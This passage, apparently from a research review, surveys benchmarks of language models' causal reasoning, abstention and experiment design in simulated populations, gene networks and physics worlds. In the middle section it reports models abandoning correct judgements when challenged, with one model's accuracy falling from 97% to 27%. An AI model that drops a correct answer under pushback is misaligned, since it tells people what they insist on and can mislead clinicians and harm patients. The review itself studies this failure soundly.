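Longer reasoning didn't reliably make models abstain when they should. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more often on unanswerable cases, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained on 72% of the impossible questions about unpredictable scenes, compared with 82% for the non-reasoning version. Yet the reasoning version expressed doubt more often than any other model the researchers checked.

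### Naming the missing information

A doctor learns little from a refusal that says only "more research is needed". *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) requires a good refusal to name the flaw in a causal claim, ask for the information that would resolve it, and decline to endorse the claim until that information arrives.

One of the 5,147 cases concerns golfers who score better with a particular brand of ball but also have more experience and train harder. A good response would be to refuse to conclude that the ball improves scores, because experience and training could explain them, and to ask whether anyone had randomly assigned the balls to players of similar skill.

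The main results cover whether models named the flaw and whether their final answers took account of it, but don't separately score whether they asked the right question. On 1,000 cases, five older models named the flaw 77% to 91% of the time. In about half of all cases, a model named the flaw and then gave a final answer that didn't take account of it. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw most often, in 91% of cases, but its final answer matched its criticism in only 42% of cases.

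Across the five models, 34% to 46% of named flaws led to a matching answer (the second figure divided by the first). The two models that Gu and colleagues tested without help abstained for about 40% of the gaps they recognised. The questions and models were quite different, so the similarity may be partly chance, but in both studies more than half of the recognised problems had no effect on the answer.

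More refusals would not necessarily be an improvement, because a doctor would soon learn to ignore a program that fails to accept most valid claims. In a separate test of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid causal claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones.

Models can also abandon correct judgements when challenged. When Geng and colleagues challenged the models' answers on 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 97% to 27%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 88% to 84%. In a clinic, a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 could correctly abstain from a diagnosis, then abandon that abstention as soon as a doctor insisted that the patient had a cold.

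The cases are fixed texts, so a model that asks the right question never gets a reply. The test can't show whether the model would have used the answer correctly.

### Choosing and running experiments

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets models collect their own evidence. In each of 3,802 episodes, one of 13 models had to find which variables directly affected an outcome in a simulated population. The variables had meaningless names, so the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about the world. It had a limited budget for observations and experiments.

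Showing that one thing affects another directly is harder than showing that it has any effect at all. In the earlier chain, contact with strep causes infection and infection causes fever. An experimenter who changed only contact would see fever change and might conclude that contact affects fever directly. To test for a direct effect, she has to hold infection fixed while changing contact.

The models often didn't run controlled experiments of this kind. Of six models tested on the same 15 problems, two ran about ten per episode and the other four ran at most one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none in 15 episodes, even when shown the causal graph and asked only for the size of each effect.

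When the researchers gave the same model data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, it found exactly the right set of direct causes in 14 of 15 problems, compared with 9 when the experiments let the other variables change.

The default budget was enough for an ordinary statistical procedure, which ran one controlled comparison per variable, to find the exact set in 299 of 300 trials. In one experiment, a budget 125 times as large raised a model's success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because the model tested more variables, though it still rarely held the other variables fixed when testing one.

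Two simple changes improved the experiments more. Limiting how many samples a model could buy at once raised the success rate from 21% to 64%, apparently because it kept the model from spending too much on a single test. When given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode and succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of episodes.

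Three other models ran controlled experiments without being told to. GPT-6 Astra, one of the three, succeeded in every episode. The other two succeeded in only 60% and 53% of episodes, less often than the best two models that followed the procedure, so running the right type of experiment did not guarantee success.

Overall, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of the errors to steps before the interpretation of evidence. This figure depends partly on how they count, because they assign each error to the first step the model missed. A model that never tested a variable therefore isn't counted as misreading the evidence about it, even if it would have.

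### Having the evidence and missing the cause

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with simulated gene networks. Each system had 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault pushed at least one trait out of its healthy range. The instructions named the three possible types of fault: a gene stuck at high activity, a gene stuck at low activity or a signal that was permanently on.

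A model could run up to 31 experiments, blocking or boosting genes, turning on signals and observing the traits. After that, it had to name the fault and then propose a treatment to restore the traits. On 20 systems of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 11 and Sonnet only 7. A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further along the network can cancel the effect of the fault.

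The researchers knew how each system worked, so they could simulate every possible fault and every experiment, including ones the models never tried. In 53 of the 60 systems in the full study, the available experiments could identify the fault. The researchers called an experiment discriminating if its result would differ between the true fault and a rival that also fitted the initial symptoms.

Across seven models, 24.1% of the chosen experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. On systems where a discriminating experiment was available, the models ran at least one in 91% of sessions. Random choice would also give a high rate. If 19.2% of experiments are discriminating, ten random ones will include at least one 88% of the time, and the models' averages ranged from 7 to 24 experiments per session. In the sessions that included a discriminating experiment,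 the models named the right fault only 30% of the time.

To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models parts of the evidence with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Range of accuracy across seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| One uninformative result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 30–53% |
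| A full record of experiments, two possible faults and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The same record and faults, without the predictions | 51–74% |
| The same record only | 37–77% |

The second row is the most relevant to abstention. The two faults predicted almost the same result, and the prompt warned that small differences were common, so the correct answer was "undetermined". Most models usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer. In a second version, which gave each model a current hypothesis, the models switched to the other fault in 5 to 13 of 43 such cases. A diagnostic program that did the same would treat a blood test that can't distinguish a cold from strep throat as evidence for one of them.

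Removing the predictions caused the largest drop, to 51%, which is no better than guessing between the two faults. The models could find a decisive result in a long record if they knew what each fault predicted, but they had trouble working out the predictions themselves. In the sore-throat case, the equivalent step is working out that a cold and strep throat both predict a negative antibody test. That may be easier for a language model because it can draw on medical texts, whereas the simulated genes had invented names.

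One result doesn't fit this explanation. Qwen 3.5 named the right fault in 77% of cases from the record alone but chose correctly in only 53% when it had to pick between two faults. Naming the fault should be harder, since there were 43 possible faults. The model may have named faults without comparing predictions.

### Testing a suspected cause in both directions

Models named the fault correctly in 71% of sessions in which they had both raised and lowered the faulty component's activity, but in only 4% of sessions in which they had changed it in just one direction. They never succeeded without testing the component. All seven models showed this pattern.

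This might mean opposite tests make the evidence easier to interpret. For example, if a gene is stuck at high activity, boosting it should change little, while blocking it may restore the traits. But a model that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly, and Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations.

The tests alone seem to do little to diagnose faults. One comparison program, which wasn't a language model, systematically blocked and boosted every gene. It also had the general formula for how genes influence one another, which the language models lacked. It predicted the results of new experiments with 93% accuracy but diagnosed only 10% of the faults.

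### Why the two studies blame different steps

Liu and colleagues find that models fail mostly when collecting evidence, while Gogleva and colleagues find that they fail mostly when using it. The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Liu and colleagues assign an error to the earliest missed step. Gogleva and colleagues count a session as having discriminating evidence if one experiment separates the true fault from at least one rival. Experiments could rule out every rival in 39 systems, but in 15 of these no single experiment was enough. A model might therefore have had discriminating evidence but not enough to identify the fault.

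The tasks also require different reasoning. In a simulated population, the model can read the answer almost directly from a controlled experiment. If the outcome changes when only one variable does, that variable is a direct cause. In a gene network, the model can learn little from a result until it has worked out how each possible fault would spread through connections it can't see.

The two studies found fairly similar success rates when the evidence needed little interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 14 of 15 problems with data from controlled experiments, and the seven models in the gene study were right in 88% to 100% of cases when they had the predictions. When the evidence needed more interpretation, success fell to 9 of 15 in the first study and to between 51% and 74% in the second.

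Collecting evidence also mattered in the gene study. On the 43 systems with a rival that an experiment could rule out, GPT-4o diagnosed 9% from its own experiments but 37% from records that came almost entirely from Claude Opus 4.6. Opus diagnosed 58% from either source. GPT-4o missed many diagnoses because it chose poor experiments, while Opus was limited mainly by what it could infer from the results. A designer can check which problem a model has by giving it another model's records.

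### Looking for a different kind of explanation

When the true cause isn't on the list, a language model may have to give up its whole approach instead of choosing another item. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 simulated worlds whose physical laws differ from ours. Some contain invisible particles, and in others a force changes over time or weakens with distance in an unusual way. A model had up to 16 rounds to place test particles in a world and watch them move. It then had to submit a written explanation and a program that predicted the motion. The prompt warned that the laws might be different but didn't mention invisible particles.

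To pass, a model needed both accurate predictions and a correct explanation, which another language model graded against an expert's marking guide. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 11 models tested, passing 26% of worlds in a single attempt and half at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving significantly after four rounds of experiments, while those of Opus 4.7 kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's parameters.

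They also examined 50 attempts by these two models that had failed to predict the motion accurately, and assigned each to one main failure.

| Main failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Did not design experiments to separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Calculated badly when particles came close together | 2 | 8 |
| Wrote code that did not match its own explanation | 5 | 0 |
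| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudged when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Ignored warning signs when fitting its law to the data | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 failed mostly in choosing the law and in calculating, while Opus 4.7's failures were spread across designing experiments and handling their results. These counts are rough because Opus 4.7 itself classified the failures and had to assign each one to a single category, even when several applied.

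In one world, the unlisted cause is ten invisible particles that pull on the visible ones, and neither model proposed them in any attempt. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could account for, then blamed noise and the chaotic motion of particles passing close to each other. In other attempts, it made the visible particles pull harder to compensate for the missing ones.

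In another world, particles that look alike exert forces of different strengths, some in the opposite direction. In all ten attempts, the models submitted a law in which every particle had the same strength. GPT-5.5 fitted such a law four times in a row with almost the same poor result and didn't try another kind. Opus 4.7 twice worked out from the data that the particles differed, but dismissed this as reading too much into the measurements.

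That caution is reasonable in general, since a more flexible law will always fit past data better. New experiments could have settled the matter. Placing a test particle close to a single source would have measured that source's strength directly, but neither model did this.

Wiemann and colleagues also cite an audit by Ríos-García and colleagues of AI agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. Gogleva and colleagues point out that an audit like this can't show where the problem comes from if nobody knows the true answer. An agent may be right to disregard a result that is irrelevant or faulty.

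### How close these experiments come to an unlisted cause

A direct test would give a model a list of possible causes and their predicted effects, leave the true cause off the list, and let the model either abstain or request evidence. Each of these six studies has only some of those features.

| Study | Supplied a list of possible causes | True cause outside the list | Allowed abstention | Returned requested evidence |
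|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | No | – | Yes | No |
| Pramono and colleagues | No | – | Yes | No |
| Geng and colleagues | No, only a causal claim | – | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gogleva and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wiemann and colleagues | No | – | No | Yes |

The physics worlds come closest to having an unlisted cause, because some of them contain particles the model isn't told about. But the model has no list of causes except what it learned in training, and it must submit a law even if it has found none that fits. In the gene study, the model knows every type of fault and the name of every component, so the true fault is always one it could name. It also lacks a full causal model, so it doesn't know in advance what each fault would produce.

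Researchers could fairly easily adapt the gene study to run leave-one-cause-out tests on a language model instead of the diagnostic program. They could tell the model that the fault is a gene stuck at high or low activity and give it the predictions for each of the 40 faults of that kind, but the true fault would be a signal left permanently on. The model could answer "none of these" at a stated penalty. Other sessions would use one of the 40 listed faults, to measure false alarms.

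Because the researchers can simulate every experiment, they could also check whether the tests a model requested could have ruled out all 40 listed faults. They would have to separately score any systems where a stuck gene produces the same results as the signal in every available experiment. A model that named the gene in such a system would be wrong, but no experiment could have shown it.
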